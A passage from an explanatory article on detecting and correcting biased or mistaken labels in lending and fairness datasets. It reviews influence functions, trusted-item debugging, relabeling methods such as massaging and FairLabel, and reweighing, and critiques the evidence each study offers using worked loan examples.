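Retraining gives the same answer, because the women's recorded repayment rate rises from 216/300 to 217/300. Changing one man's label changes the gap by only 1/700, or 0.14 points, because the group of men is larger.

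In logistic regression, an example's loss gradient is (p − y) times its features, where p is the prediction and y is the label. The prediction cancels out in g′ − g, so the estimated effect of changing a label depends on the person's features and the recorded label, not on how improbable that label was. All 84 women recorded as defaulters get the same score, although 54 of them repaid and 30 did not.

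### When the estimate fails

The formula needs a group measure that changes smoothly with the weights, but approval rates change in jumps. With a cutoff of 80%, the first 23 corrections in the example change no decisions, and the 24th gets all 300 women approved. Researchers often use average predicted probabilities instead. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) defines a group's false positive rate this way. Closing a gap in average probabilities doesn't guarantee closing the gap in approvals.

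The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point. This is true of logistic regression with standard safeguards, but generally not of neural networks. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found that even a refined version of the formula greatly underestimated the effect of removing data from a neural network with a single layer of 10 units. The formula can also be slow to compute. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) tested four influence methods on a neural network using a small dataset of students, and the methods took between about one hour and 70 hours for each person tested.

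Boosted trees have no smooth weights for their splits, so influence methods for these models assume that changing the data would alter the values at the ends of the branches but not the splits. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) compared several such methods on 22 datasets in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*. Their own method, BoostIn, did as well as or better than earlier work and ran about 10,000 times faster than the direct adaptation of influence functions, which was slower than retraining the model.

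Brophy and colleagues also found that retraining after removing one example at a time, which many researchers treat as the gold standard, was poor at finding the most influential set of examples. By definition, it identifies the single most influential example. But removing even one example can change some splits, and those changes are a poor guide to what would happen if the auditor removed 50.

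The formula is also less reliable for sets of labels. To estimate the effect of changing many labels, an auditor usually adds up the individual effects, which assumes that changing one label doesn't alter the effects of changing the others. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the highest-ranked examples tend to resemble one another, so a list of the top 50 can be highly redundant. Pradhan and colleagues reduced the error from adding individual effects by including a second-order term for the overlap between examples. An auditor with a shortlist can avoid the approximation by changing those labels, retraining the model once and measuring the actual gap.

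### Label errors and group calibration

Before looking for harmful labels, Adebayo and colleagues measured how much label errors affect different groups. They treated the original labels as correct and flipped up to 30% of them at random, in either the test data or the training data. They then recorded the change in each group's calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Their datasets covered American census records, online comments and the customers of a large commercial bank.

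Label errors in the test data distorted the audit even though the model stayed the same. In an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the test labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. Label errors in the training data had a similar effect on the model itself, and flipping 5% of labels could significantly change the results for the smallest group. On average, the percentage change in calibration error was 1.5 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

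Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a small group leaves the model too few correct examples to learn from. That is plausible, but the figure of 1.5 compares percentage changes, which depend on each group's starting error, so it doesn't show which group's error grew by more points. A rise from 2 points to 3 is a 50% change, while a larger rise, from 6 points to 8, is a 33% change.

Training methods designed to tolerate label errors did not solve the problem. In an image test where the minority made up 30% of the data, these methods kept the majority's calibration stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the minority's calibration was sensitive to even low levels of error.

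Adebayo and colleagues then used influence functions to look for the errors. They flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels at random, ranked the labels by their estimated effect on a group's calibration, and counted how many of the top 50 they had flipped. They report that this improved on other approaches by 10% to 40%. The table shows results for the bank's customers.

| How the method ranked training examples | Share of flagged labels that were wrong |
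|---|---|
| Effect of changing the label on the group measure | 69% |
| Effect of giving the example more weight | 51% |
| Size of the model's error on the example | 21% |
| Confident learning | 15% |

Since 10% to 30% of all labels were wrong, an auditor who picked 50 at random would on average have done about as well as the last two methods. But the comparison favors influence functions, because they could use test data with correct labels and the other two could not. A lender whose test records contain the same mistakes as its training records would lose that advantage.

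Another weakness of the bank data as a test of lending is that its label is the bank's own estimate of each customer's probability of default. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find labels that differ from this estimate, not labels that differ from actual repayment. Adebayo and colleagues also ran the influence method only on logistic regression and only with random errors.

They then corrected labels automatically. With 20% of the training labels wrong, they flipped the fifth of labels with the highest influence and trained the model a little further. Calibration improved in every group, and most in the smallest. They also offer a proof that such relabeling cannot make a group's calibration worse, but it shows only that an upper limit on the calibration error falls. The error itself can still rise, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

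### A harmful label can be correct

Researchers often call a label or training example "harmful" if changing or removing it would improve the result they care about. A label is wrong if it differs from what actually happened. In the example of the women's loans, where the women's scores are too low, a harmful label can be wrong or correct, and so can a label that isn't harmful.

| | The label is wrong | The label is correct |
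|---|---|---|
| Changing it narrows the gap | A woman repaid, but the lender recorded a default | A woman defaulted, and the lender recorded a default |
| Changing it widens the gap | A man repaid, but the lender recorded a default | A man defaulted, and the lender recorded a default |

An auditor who looks only for labels whose correction would narrow the gap will miss the men wrongly labeled as having defaulted. Correcting those labels would make the model more accurate about men but widen the gap.

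In some kinds of data, the labels that harm a model's predictions are mostly the same ones that are wrong. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, took handwritten fours and nines and relabeled 20% of the nines as fours. They scored each training image by how much it worsened predictions for the test images that the model got wrong. With a suitable threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. A digit's shape nearly always makes its correct label clear, so few correct labels look like mistakes. On chest X-rays, where the right label is harder to see, the false labels still tended to have higher scores.

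Even with digits, a harmful training example can have the right label. In one case, a model trained on the original data, with no added errors, mistook a four for a two. The most harmful training images were real twos that looked like that four.

Thandri and Pradhan draw a stronger conclusion from influence scores, that finding labeling errors is an effective way to reduce unfairness. They trained logistic regressions on German Credit, the COMPAS data on reoffending, census data and records of police stops in New York. They then flipped labels in order of their estimated effect on demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favorable predictions for both groups. On most datasets, flipping fewer than 5% of the labels achieved parity. They describe the flipped labels as "potentially mislabeled".

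The small number of flips is weak evidence of mislabeling, because it depends only on women's share of borrowers and the size of the gap. In the example, women are 30% of borrowers and the gap is 18 points, so flipping 0.30 × 0.18, or 5.4%, of all labels closes it. Flipping the labels of any 54 of the 84 women recorded as defaulters would close the gap. A random choice of 54 would correct about 35 false defaults and turn about 19 real ones into false repayments. Flipping 126 men's repayments to defaults would also close the gap, but every change would create an error.

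The same records could also come from a group in which 72% of women really repaid. The method would then recommend the same label flips, and all of them would be wrong.

In one of their comparisons, Thandri and Pradhan flipped labels at random, which also produced equal rates once they had flipped close to half of them. At that point the labels contain almost no information about who repaid, so the model scores everyone about the same. The equal rates are therefore not evidence that half the original labels were mistakes.

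When the rates became equal, accuracy had fallen by between 4.8% and 44%, depending on the method of choosing which labels to flip. The drop could mean that many of the flipped labels were correct, but accuracy would also fall if every flip was right and the test data contained the same errors. Thandri and Pradhan had no independent record of the true outcomes, so their experiment can't show whether many of the flipped labels were correct.

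They also found that flipping more labels reversed the gap, so the model favored the group it had previously disadvantaged. They suggest stopping once the gap falls below a chosen threshold. But a lender that is actually correcting mistakes should fix every wrong label it finds, whichever way the gap moves.

### Using a few verified cases

An auditor can bring in outside evidence by verifying a small number of cases. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) presents a method, DUTI, for when experts have checked a few "trusted items", but too few to train a good model. DUTI looks for the fewest changes to the training labels that would make the retrained model classify the trusted items correctly and also agree with the changed labels.

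Trying every combination of changes would take too long, so DUTI lets labels change by degrees. A loan recorded as a default might become 70% default and 30% repaid. The method then minimizes

loss on trusted items + loss on relabeled training data + γ × average share of each label changed

A large γ penalizes label changes heavily, so DUTI changes very few. DUTI starts with γ just low enough to allow a change, halves it in each round, and flags any label whose most likely value has switched. It stops once it has flagged as many labels as the experts are willing to check. Labels that switch in earlier rounds rank higher.

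An influence function needs only one step, because it estimates how a small change in each label would affect the loss on the trusted items. DUTI retrains the model repeatedly as the labels change, so it can account for effects that the one-step estimate misses, but it is slower. The 2018 version could handle only a few thousand training examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested DUTI on German Credit, which they describe as biased against applicants aged 25 or under. They removed age from the features and divided the 1,000 applicants into three sets.

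| Set | Applicants | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 620 older | Original |
| Trusted | 20 younger and 20 older | Predictions of a model trained on the reference set |
| Training | 170 younger and 170 older | Original |

"Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items" counted a training label as a "bug" if it disagreed with the prediction of a model trained on the 620 older applicants. By this definition, 96 of the 340 labels were bugs. The paper's method, DUTI, found them more reliably than an influence function, a nearest-neighbor rule, or a third method that was given the number of bugs to look for.

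But these 96 labels were not known errors. The labels in German Credit record how borrowers repaid, and any imperfect model will disagree with some real outcomes. The bugs made up 28% of the training labels. A model that approved everyone would have produced about as many, since 30% of all the loans in the dataset are bad. The trusted labels were also the reference model's predictions, not verified repayments. The experiment shows that DUTI can recover a rule learned from older applicants. Treating this as finding age bias assumes that the rule is also right for younger people. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether fixing the bugs changed anyone's approval.

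Their test on handwritten digits is more convincing, because they knew the correct labels. They blurred 400 images so heavily that a neural network misclassified 133 of them, then used the network's predictions as training labels. With 160 trusted images, DUTI's first 200 suggestions included the right correction for more than half of the 133 errors.

Lending is harder, because even a safe borrower may default through bad luck. If the trusted items include such a borrower, making the model predict that default could require DUTI to relabel similar borrowers' repayments as defaults. Lenders would do better to choose groups of trusted loans and require the model to match each group's average repayment rate.

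Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misclassify trusted items even when every training label is right. The model may be too simple to represent the real pattern, it may have few similar training examples, or it may fit random outcomes too closely. In each case DUTI still flags labels, even though they are all correct. The trusted items also won't reveal a model's bias if the model already classifies all of them correctly.

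### Finding harmful groups of examples

A list of individual labels is hard to interpret, and systematic faults usually affect many records at once. Pradhan and colleagues therefore built Gopher, a tool that searches for groups of training examples that share a description and whose removal would shrink a gap. It starts with simple descriptions, such as "aged 45 or over", that each cover at least 5% of the data. It estimates the effect of removing each group, then combines descriptions, keeping a combination only if removing the examples that fit it would shrink the gap more than removing either of the broader groups it combines. Finally, it ranks the groups by effect divided by size and skips those that overlap too much.

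On German Credit, a logistic regression favored applicants aged 45 or over. Gopher's top result was women in that age range, who made up 5% of the training data. When Pradhan and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, the gap in favorable predictions between older and younger applicants shrank by 55.2%. Removing older men who had duly repaid all their credit, another 6.25% of the data, shrank it by 35.8%. (The dataset doesn't reliably record sex, so "women" and "men" are doubtful descriptions here.)

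Pradhan and colleagues say that these groups of records may contain errors. They found that most of the older people in the groups were labeled "low credit risk", but those labels could easily be right. Deleting these records makes older applicants look riskier in the training data, which can close the gap between older and younger applicants without helping any younger person who would repay.

Gopher can also suggest changes to people's features. For the first group, it suggested recording the older women as men under 45, which shrank the gap by 42% but would not correct the data. Pradhan and colleagues note that deleting the whole dataset would leave a perfectly unbiased model that guesses at random.

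Still, a harmful group can reveal a real fault in the data. The Adult census dataset lists household income for married people, and it includes more married men than married women. Removing all married people, about 47% of the records, eliminated almost all of the gap between men and women. Gopher ranked this group low because of its size. To understand the result, an auditor would have needed to know how the data was collected.

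Pradhan and colleagues also tested Gopher's approach on deliberate sabotage, adding false records that resembled genuine ones but were designed to make a model less fair. A standard outlier detector found none of them. When the researchers grouped similar records and ranked the groups by influence, the top two groups contained almost 70% of the false records.

*Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024) extends the search to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Instead of an influence function, it uses "machine unlearning", which updates the trees as if they had been trained without the removed examples. *IFFair* (2025) changes each example's weight based on its influence on the two groups, without declaring any label wrong.

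### Tracing one applicant's rejection

Kim and colleagues look for the fewest training label changes that would reverse the prediction for one person. They rank training labels by combining two scores. One is the label's effect in a linear regression, where each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The other is how similarly the neural network processes the training example and that person. They then flip the highest-ranked labels, retrain the network and check the new prediction.

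On German Credit, trying every eligible training label showed that flipping just one could reverse the prediction for 38 of the 182 people tested (21%). Within a limited number of attempts, the ranking found all 38, while random choices found 17. On a larger dataset about credit default, changing at most 0.1% of the labels reversed 18 of 200 predictions. The true number may be higher, because the search could not cover every combination.

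Kim and colleagues present such a reversal as evidence that label bias may have affected the prediction. The reversal directly shows that the decision was fragile, which can happen even when every label is correct. For example, the model might have treated a new applicant differently if one past borrower had kept a job and repaid. Neural networks can also give different answers when trained twice on the same data, so a lender should first retrain several times on the unchanged labels to see how often the prediction reverses anyway.

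When a rejection depends on only one or two training labels, the lender can check the payment history behind them. A wrong label would justify a new decision. If the labels are right, the rejection still depended on what happened to one or two other borrowers, which is a good reason to have a person review the application.

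## Correcting labels with different error rates for each group

A lender may suspect that its records are wrong more often for one group than for another. Several methods assume that such errors have lowered one group's recorded repayment rate or raised another's, and change or delete labels group by group to compensate.

### Massaging

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call one such method "massaging". It trains a model on the recorded labels and uses it to score everyone. It then lists the people in the disadvantaged group who have unfavorable labels, highest scores first, and the people in the favored group who have favorable labels, lowest scores first. It reverses the first M labels on each list, where

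M = gap in favorable labels × (size of one group × size of the other) ÷ total

Kamiran and Calders's example has ten job applicants. Employers hired four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 points, so M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1. The highest-scoring rejected woman has a 40% predicted chance of being hired, and the lowest-scoring hired man has 69%. Massaging changes her label to "hired" and his to "rejected", which leaves three hires in each group. Both original labels were more likely than the new ones, according to the model's predictions.

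The final model trains on the changed labels and doesn't need anyone's group as an input when it makes predictions. Kamiran and Calders tested massaging on crime data and on census data from the United States and the Netherlands, and it gave some of the best combinations of high accuracy and a small gap in favorable predictions. The correction carried over best to models that follow individual labels closely, such as decision trees. When a nearest-neighbor model averaged over more neighbors, both its accuracy and the remaining gap increased.

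They measured accuracy against the original test labels. They accept that requiring high accuracy is debatable if those labels are biased, but they kept the measure because any alternative would require assumptions about whose labels were wrong.

### Decoupled confident learning

Standard confident learning missed all 54 false defaults in the earlier example of women's loans because it used the same thresholds for women and men. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) describes a method that trains a separate model and calculates separate thresholds for each group. Within each group, the method deletes an unfavorable label if the person's predicted chance of a favorable label is at least the average among people who have favorable labels. It deletes a favorable label if that chance is no higher than the average among people who have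 unfavorable labels.

Suppose 200 of the 300 women had held their jobs for years and 100 had just started new ones. The lender wrongly recorded a fifth of the repayments in each set as defaults.

| Women | Truly repaid | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as defaulted | False defaults | Predicted repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long in their jobs | 195 of 200 | 156 | 44 | 39 | 78% |
| New in their jobs | 75 of 100 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 60% |

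The average prediction is 73% for women recorded as repaying and 69% for those recorded as defaulting. The method therefore deletes the 44 recorded defaults among women who have been in their jobs a long time, 39 of which are false. It also deletes the 60 recorded repayments among women in new jobs, all of which are correct.

With an 80% cutoff, a model trained on the original records would reject all 300 women. A model trained after the deletions would approve the women who had been in their jobs a long time and reject the others, as would a model trained on perfect labels. But the model trained after the deletions would predict 100% for the first group and 0% for the second, when the true rates are 97.5% and 75%.

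Li and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial examples, 30% of them from a minority group. They flipped 40% of the minority's favorable labels, 20% of the majority's unfavorable labels, and 5% of the rest. Their method found more of these errors than standard confident learning, especially in the minority. Standard confident learning left the minority with a higher rate of false unfavorable labels than deleting examples at random would have.

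The design favored separate models for the two groups, because the features predicted outcomes in almost unrelated ways in each. If one group of real borrowers were small, its separate model would also have few examples to learn from.

### Adjusting the thresholds and cross-checking between groups

*Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also trains one model on each group, but then scores everyone with both models. It drops an example if either model flags its label, and trains a third model on the rest.

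Members of an underrepresented group may get low confidence scores even when their labels are right, so the method lowers its thresholds to protect them. It averages log(1 + x + x²/2) for each confidence score x instead of the scores themselves, which lowers 100% to 92% but 50% only to 49%. It then subtracts a further margin. On artificial data with 40% of the targeted labels flipped in both groups, this cut the final model's error from 3.6% to 0.9%, while the gap between groups was close to zero either way.

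On the Adult income data, Zhang, Li and colleagues flipped 20% of men's unfavorable labels and 20% of women's favorable ones. Their method had an error of 15.8% and an equal-opportunity gap of 12 points, compared with 22.6% and 17 points for standard confident learning. Results on the COMPAS reoffending data were mixed. When they flipped 40% of favorable labels in the disadvantaged group only, their method had a lower error than a rival that reweights the data (30% versus 41%) but a larger gap (16 points versus 4).

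Unlike decoupled confident learning, cross-checking assumes that the same features predict repayment in the same way in both groups. If they don't, a model trained on one group will flag correct labels in the other as errors.

### Fair-OBNC

*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) adapts an older method, Ordering-Based Noise Correction (OBNC). OBNC trains many models on random samples of the data, ranks the labels that most models' predictions contradict by the size of the majority, and flips those at the top. Fair-OBNC goes down the same list but flips a label only if this brings its group's rate of positive labels closer to the overall rate. It stops when the rates are close enough, when it reaches a limit on flips, or when the remaining majorities are too small. If the user allows no gap between the rates, the target number of flips is the same as in massaging.

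The test data were bank account applications, and a positive label meant fraud. The researchers shuffled the age column, which removed any real connection between age and fraud. They then added errors only to the labels of applicants aged 50 or over.

The table shows the share of all labels that were correct after some of the older group's honest applications were relabeled as fraud. The values in the "no correction" column follow from the design, because the two age groups were about equal in size and about 1% of applications were fraudulent.

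| Honest older applicants relabeled as fraud | No correction | OBNC | Massaging | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 75.2% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 77.3% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 20% | 90.1% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 92.4% |

Fair-OBNC restored some correct labels, but its scores make the improvement look larger than it was. Massaging did slightly worse than leaving the data alone, because it fixed about half of the older group's errors and created about as many in the younger group. Fair-OBNC also created errors in the younger group. At the highest error rate, it reduced the share of honest older applicants falsely labeled as fraud from 20% to 11.3%, but it falsely labeled 3.8% of honest younger applicants as fraud.

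When the researchers hid 20% of the older group's real frauds instead, Fair-OBNC left 19.4% of them mislabeled and wrongly cleared 6.4% of the younger group's frauds. It still scored 99.8% because fraud was so rare.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that Fair-OBNC increased demographic parity by 150% on average, compared with training on the uncorrected labels. They measure demographic parity by dividing the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, so a 150% increase would raise the ratio from 0.30 to 0.75, for example. The model caught slightly fewer frauds than one trained without any correction.

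The ratio also compares fraud flags rather than approvals, and the model flagged only the riskiest 1% of applicants. If the two groups were the same size, a ratio of 0.30 would mean flagging about 0.5% of one group and 1.5% of the other. If the bank accepted everyone else, the adverse impact ratio, which compares approval rates, would be 0.99. Massaging reduced the fraud-flag ratio to zero at every error rate because the applicants whose labels it had changed to fraud got the highest scores and filled the top 1%.

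Prevalence sampling, which changes how often each group's examples appear but not their labels, produced models with similar demographic parity. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also point out that ignoring age when looking for errors worked partly because they had shuffled it. In real data, other features often reveal a person's group. In *GFLC*, Sulaiman and Roy (2025) tested a successor method that compares similar applicants. They used the same fraud dataset and reported the clearest improvements at high error rates.

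### FairLabel

*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) assumes that label errors usually hurt the minority. The method trains a model on the majority only and applies it to the minority. It then changes unfavorable labels to favorable wherever the model predicts a favorable outcome. An optional second step does the reverse, using a model trained on the minority to change favorable labels in the majority to unfavorable.

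Sengamedu and Pham tested FairLabel on artificial datasets of 100,000 examples, in which group membership was random and had no effect on the true outcome. After they changed 20% of the minority's favorable labels to unfavorable, FairLabel had a "correct flip rate" of 86.7%, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on everyone. They describe this as how often a correction is right, but they define it as a true positive rate, which is the share of injected errors that the method fixes. That rate doesn't count wrong changes, and FairLabel made more of them. They call the increase slight, although the rate they report for wrong changes rose from 11.5% to 20.0%.

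On real data, FairLabel could overcorrect. On Adult, the ratio of the two groups' favorable prediction rates rose from 0.31 to 0.67. On COMPAS, it rose from 0.62 to 1.16, so the model ended up favoring the group it had previously disadvantaged.

### Results on credit data

Only three of these experiments used credit data. Kamiran and Calders first tried massaging on a credit approval dataset in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009) and reported that it significantly reduced the gap without much loss of accuracy.

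Zhang, Li and colleagues compared women with men in records of 30,000 credit card clients. The table shows their results after flipping labels in both groups.

| Method | Error, 20% flipped | Equal-opportunity gap | Error, 40% flipped | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard confident learning | 21.1% | 4 points | 20.5% | 3 points |
| Reweighting | 19.6% | 2 points | 20.5% | 2 points |
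| Their method | 19.1% | 1 point | 19.3% | 2 points |

Their method did best, but the differences are small, and most of the gaps varied by about a point between runs. About 22% of the clients in this dataset defaulted, so predicting repayment for everyone would be wrong for about 22% of them. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on the flipped labels without correction, so it can't show how much the corrections helped.

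FairLabel raised the approval ratio on German Credit from 0.90 to 1.03. The original ratio already passed the four-fifths benchmark, and the dataset doesn't reliably record sex. Sengamedu and Pham report neither accuracy nor default rates for this test.

None of the three credit experiments reports how many wrong labels the method found.

### When the groups really differ

Most of these experiments inject a known bias and then test a method designed to remove that kind of bias. For example, FairLabel's main test changed favorable labels for the minority to unfavorable ones, and the method's first step only makes changes in the opposite direction. A lender doesn't know whether its records are biased, in which direction, or by how much.

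In the example of 300 women and 700 men, the recorded repayment rates are 72% for women and 90% for men. Massaging changes about 38 of the women's defaults to repayments and about 38 of the men's repayments to defaults (0.18 × 300 × 700 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 38). If sex is the model's only input, FairLabel's first step changes all 84 of the women's defaults to repayments, because a model trained on men predicts a 90% chance of repayment for everyone. Each method makes the same changes whether or not the records are correct.

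| | 54 women's defaults are false | Every label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before any correction | 54 | 0 |
| Wrong labels after massaging | About 81 | 76 |
| Wrong labels after FairLabel's first step | 30 | 84 |
| Defaults among 300 new women if the lender approves them all | 30 (10%) | 84 (28%) |

After either correction, a model with an 80% cutoff approves all the women. If the 54 defaults are false, this is the right decision, even though massaging has increased the number of wrong labels. If every label is right, the lender approves a group with a 28% default rate, above the 20% it meant to allow.

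Decoupled confident learning has the same problem. Even if all the recorded defaults among women who had held their jobs for a long time were real, the method would delete those records and predict that every woman in this group will repay, although 22% would default.

Part of a gap between groups may also have a non-discriminatory explanation, such as a difference in education. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders criticize earlier methods for removing the whole gap even in such cases.

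A missing feature can also look like label bias. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) trained a model on admissions scores for 1,112 applicants to a master's program. Before they injected any bias, the model rated an application about 0.6 points higher, on a scale from 4 to 20, when they changed it to appear to come from a woman. The estimate was imprecise, but the difference nearly vanished in models with more information about applicants, which suggests that the scores weren't biased and that correcting them would have addressed the wrong problem. Isley and colleagues warn that the effects of label bias and missing features are often indistinguishable in practice.

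### Using verified samples

One argument for injecting errors is that researchers then know exactly which labels are wrong. Sengamedu and Pham note that in real datasets they can't count how many of their label changes are correct. Outside knowledge may also make an assumption about bias reasonable. Kamiran and Calders give the example of interviewers surveying patients at hospitals in different towns. If one interviewer records far more anxiety than the others, the cause may more likely be the interviewer's judgment than a real difference between the towns. A lender could reason the same way about two branches with similar customers but very different recorded default rates.

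Kamiran and Calders also argue that equal treatment may matter even when the labels are correct, for example if one ethnic group defaults more often because fewer of its members have family who can help them after a job loss. This is a good reason to keep ethnicity out of the model, but a weaker reason to record real defaults as repayments.

A lender can measure the error rates by checking a random sample of payment histories. If the women's recorded repayments are correct, checking 40 of their 84 recorded defaults lets the lender estimate their true repayment rate to within about 3 points. If all 40 are real defaults, the lender should not adjust the women's recorded repayment rate of 72%.

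A verified sample can also show which kinds of borrowers have the most label errors. Sulaiman and Roy describe a 2023 method by Tjandra and Wiens for medical records, in which an expert checks a small "alignment set". The method uses this set to learn where errors tend to occur and weights the rest of the training data accordingly. It would suit a lender whose software mishandled certain accounts, but it wouldn't help with labels based on past rejections, because an expert can't verify them.

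### Tests on errors that nobody injected

Li and colleagues ran one test on natural errors, using social media posts about young adults and seniors. The labels came from a single question asking whether a post was hate speech. They compared these labels with a more careful measure that combined eight questions and left out inconsistent raters. Decoupled confident learning found more of the labels that disagreed with this measure than standard confident learning did, with similar precision. It also reduced the share of hateful posts labeled as harmless in both groups. They did not test a model trained on the cleaned labels.

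*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) is a more recent test that used mistakes made by automated labeling tools. Its method, Canola, did better than an existing tool on every dataset. But on one dataset where 40% to 78% of labels were wrong, 36% to 68% were still wrong afterward, and another method the paper tested sometimes made the labels worse. The results aren't broken down by demographic group, and none of the data is about credit.

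A lender with a few hundred verified loans could run a more relevant test itself. It would restore the original labels on those loans, apply a correction method to all its records, and count how many verified loans in each group the method labeled correctly.

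## Corrections that leave the labels alone

A lender that doubts its labels but can't tell which ones are wrong can still count some past loans more heavily than others, choose a different model, set a separate cutoff for each group, or collect better information about applicants. Researchers have measured what several of these options cost, so label cleaning can be compared with them.

### Reweighing

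Reweighing changes how much each past loan counts in training. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy proposed it in 2009. Unlike massaging, it keeps every label and gives each loan the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is the share of loans that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it.

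Suppose a lender has 1,000 past loans, 30% of them to one group. Half of that group's loans are labeled good, compared with 70% of all loans.

| Past loans | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group, good | 150 | 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 0.15 = 1.4 | 210 |
| The group, bad | 150 | 0.30 × 0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 0.6 | 90 |
| Everyone else, good | 550 | 0.70 × 0.70 ÷ 0.55 = 0.89 | 490 |
| Everyone else, bad | 150 | 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 1.4 | 210 |

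After weighting, 70% of the labels are good in both groups. Training then minimizes a weighted average of the model's errors, so a mistake on one of the group's good loans counts more than twice as much as a mistake on one of its bad loans. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input.

In the earlier example of 300 women and 700 men, the recorded repayment rates of 72% and 90% both become 84.6%. If sex is the model's only input, it predicts about 85% for everyone, so a lender with an 80% cutoff approves everyone. As with massaging, approving everyone is right only if 54 of the women's defaults are false.

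Reweighing adds no new label errors, but it doesn't find existing ones. All 84 women recorded as defaulters get the same weight of 0.55, whether or not they repaid. If most of the false defaults came from one branch, the model could still learn that the branch's customers are risky.

### What reweighing costs

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested reweighing on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. It compared a marginalized group, defined by ethnicity and economic position, with other applicants.

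| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With reweighing | 1.1 points lower than without | 0.85 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The logistic regression did not use sensitive attributes, yet creditworthy members of the group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved than other creditworthy applicants. The neural network was more accurate but had a wider gap in approval rates. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalizes the first model when those predictions are correct.

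It is unclear from Alcarva's abstract which model the reweighing result belongs to. The AUC after reweighing would be 0.723 if the original model was the logistic regression and 0.781 if it was the neural network. The adversarial result is easier to interpret. A lender that uses the logistic regression could improve both its AUC and its ratio by switching to the debiased model.

Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. That may be true when accuracy is measured by AUC, but lenders care about profit. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2022) also measured profit. It tested eight methods on seven credit datasets and compared applicants under 25 with older ones. The table shows the average changes from an ordinary model for four of the methods.

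| Method | AUC | Profit | Reduction in approval gap | Reduction in error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −3.2% | −23.0% | 66% | 61% |
| Penalty for scores related to age group | +0.4% | −4.3% | 12% | 9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −0.2% | −13.9% | 9% | 3% |
| Reversing decisions near the cutoff | −8.6% | −30.7% | 75% | 75% |

Adversarial debiasing barely changed the AUC but cut profit by 14%, so the loss of 1.1 AUC points in Alcarva's result doesn't show how much profit a lender would lose. Adversarial debiasing also narrowed the approval gap much less here than it did for Alcarva's lender, so a method's success on one portfolio is little evidence of how well it will work on another.

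The profit figures depend on assumptions about what loans earn. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann assumed that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of the amount lent, and that a default loses anywhere from none to all of it, with an average of 27.5%. They also subtracted the missed earnings whenever a model rejected someone who would have repaid. The lender in the first section lost nine times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. Approving riskier applicants could cost such a lender considerably more.

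Reducing the error-rate gap cost much less profit than eliminating it. With the best combination of method and model for each dataset, the researchers could bring the gap below 0.2 on their measure at an average cost of 4.9% of profit. Eliminating it cost more than 35%. The 4.9% figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best combinations using the same test data they used to measure the results.

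Both studies also judged the models against recorded labels. If those labels are biased, part of the measured cost is not real. In the example of the women's loans, if the lender approved 300 similar women, the labels would show 84 defaults when only 30 had happened, so the lender would record a loss on loans that had made money.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Models with the same accuracy can treat groups differently. Suppose two models each wrongly approve 100 people and wrongly reject another 100. The first model's wrong rejections are 80 people from group B and 20 from group A, while the second's are 50 from each. The lender can choose the second model without losing accuracy.

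Researchers call this "model multiplicity". According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), it means that accuracy and fairness do not always have to conflict. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every model with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find it.

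To run the search, a lender trains many models with different features and settings, measures each one's accuracy and approval gap, discards those that are too inaccurate, and picks the remaining model with the smallest gap. Because the smallest of many measured gaps is partly due to luck, the lender should then measure that model's gap again on applications that weren't used in the search.

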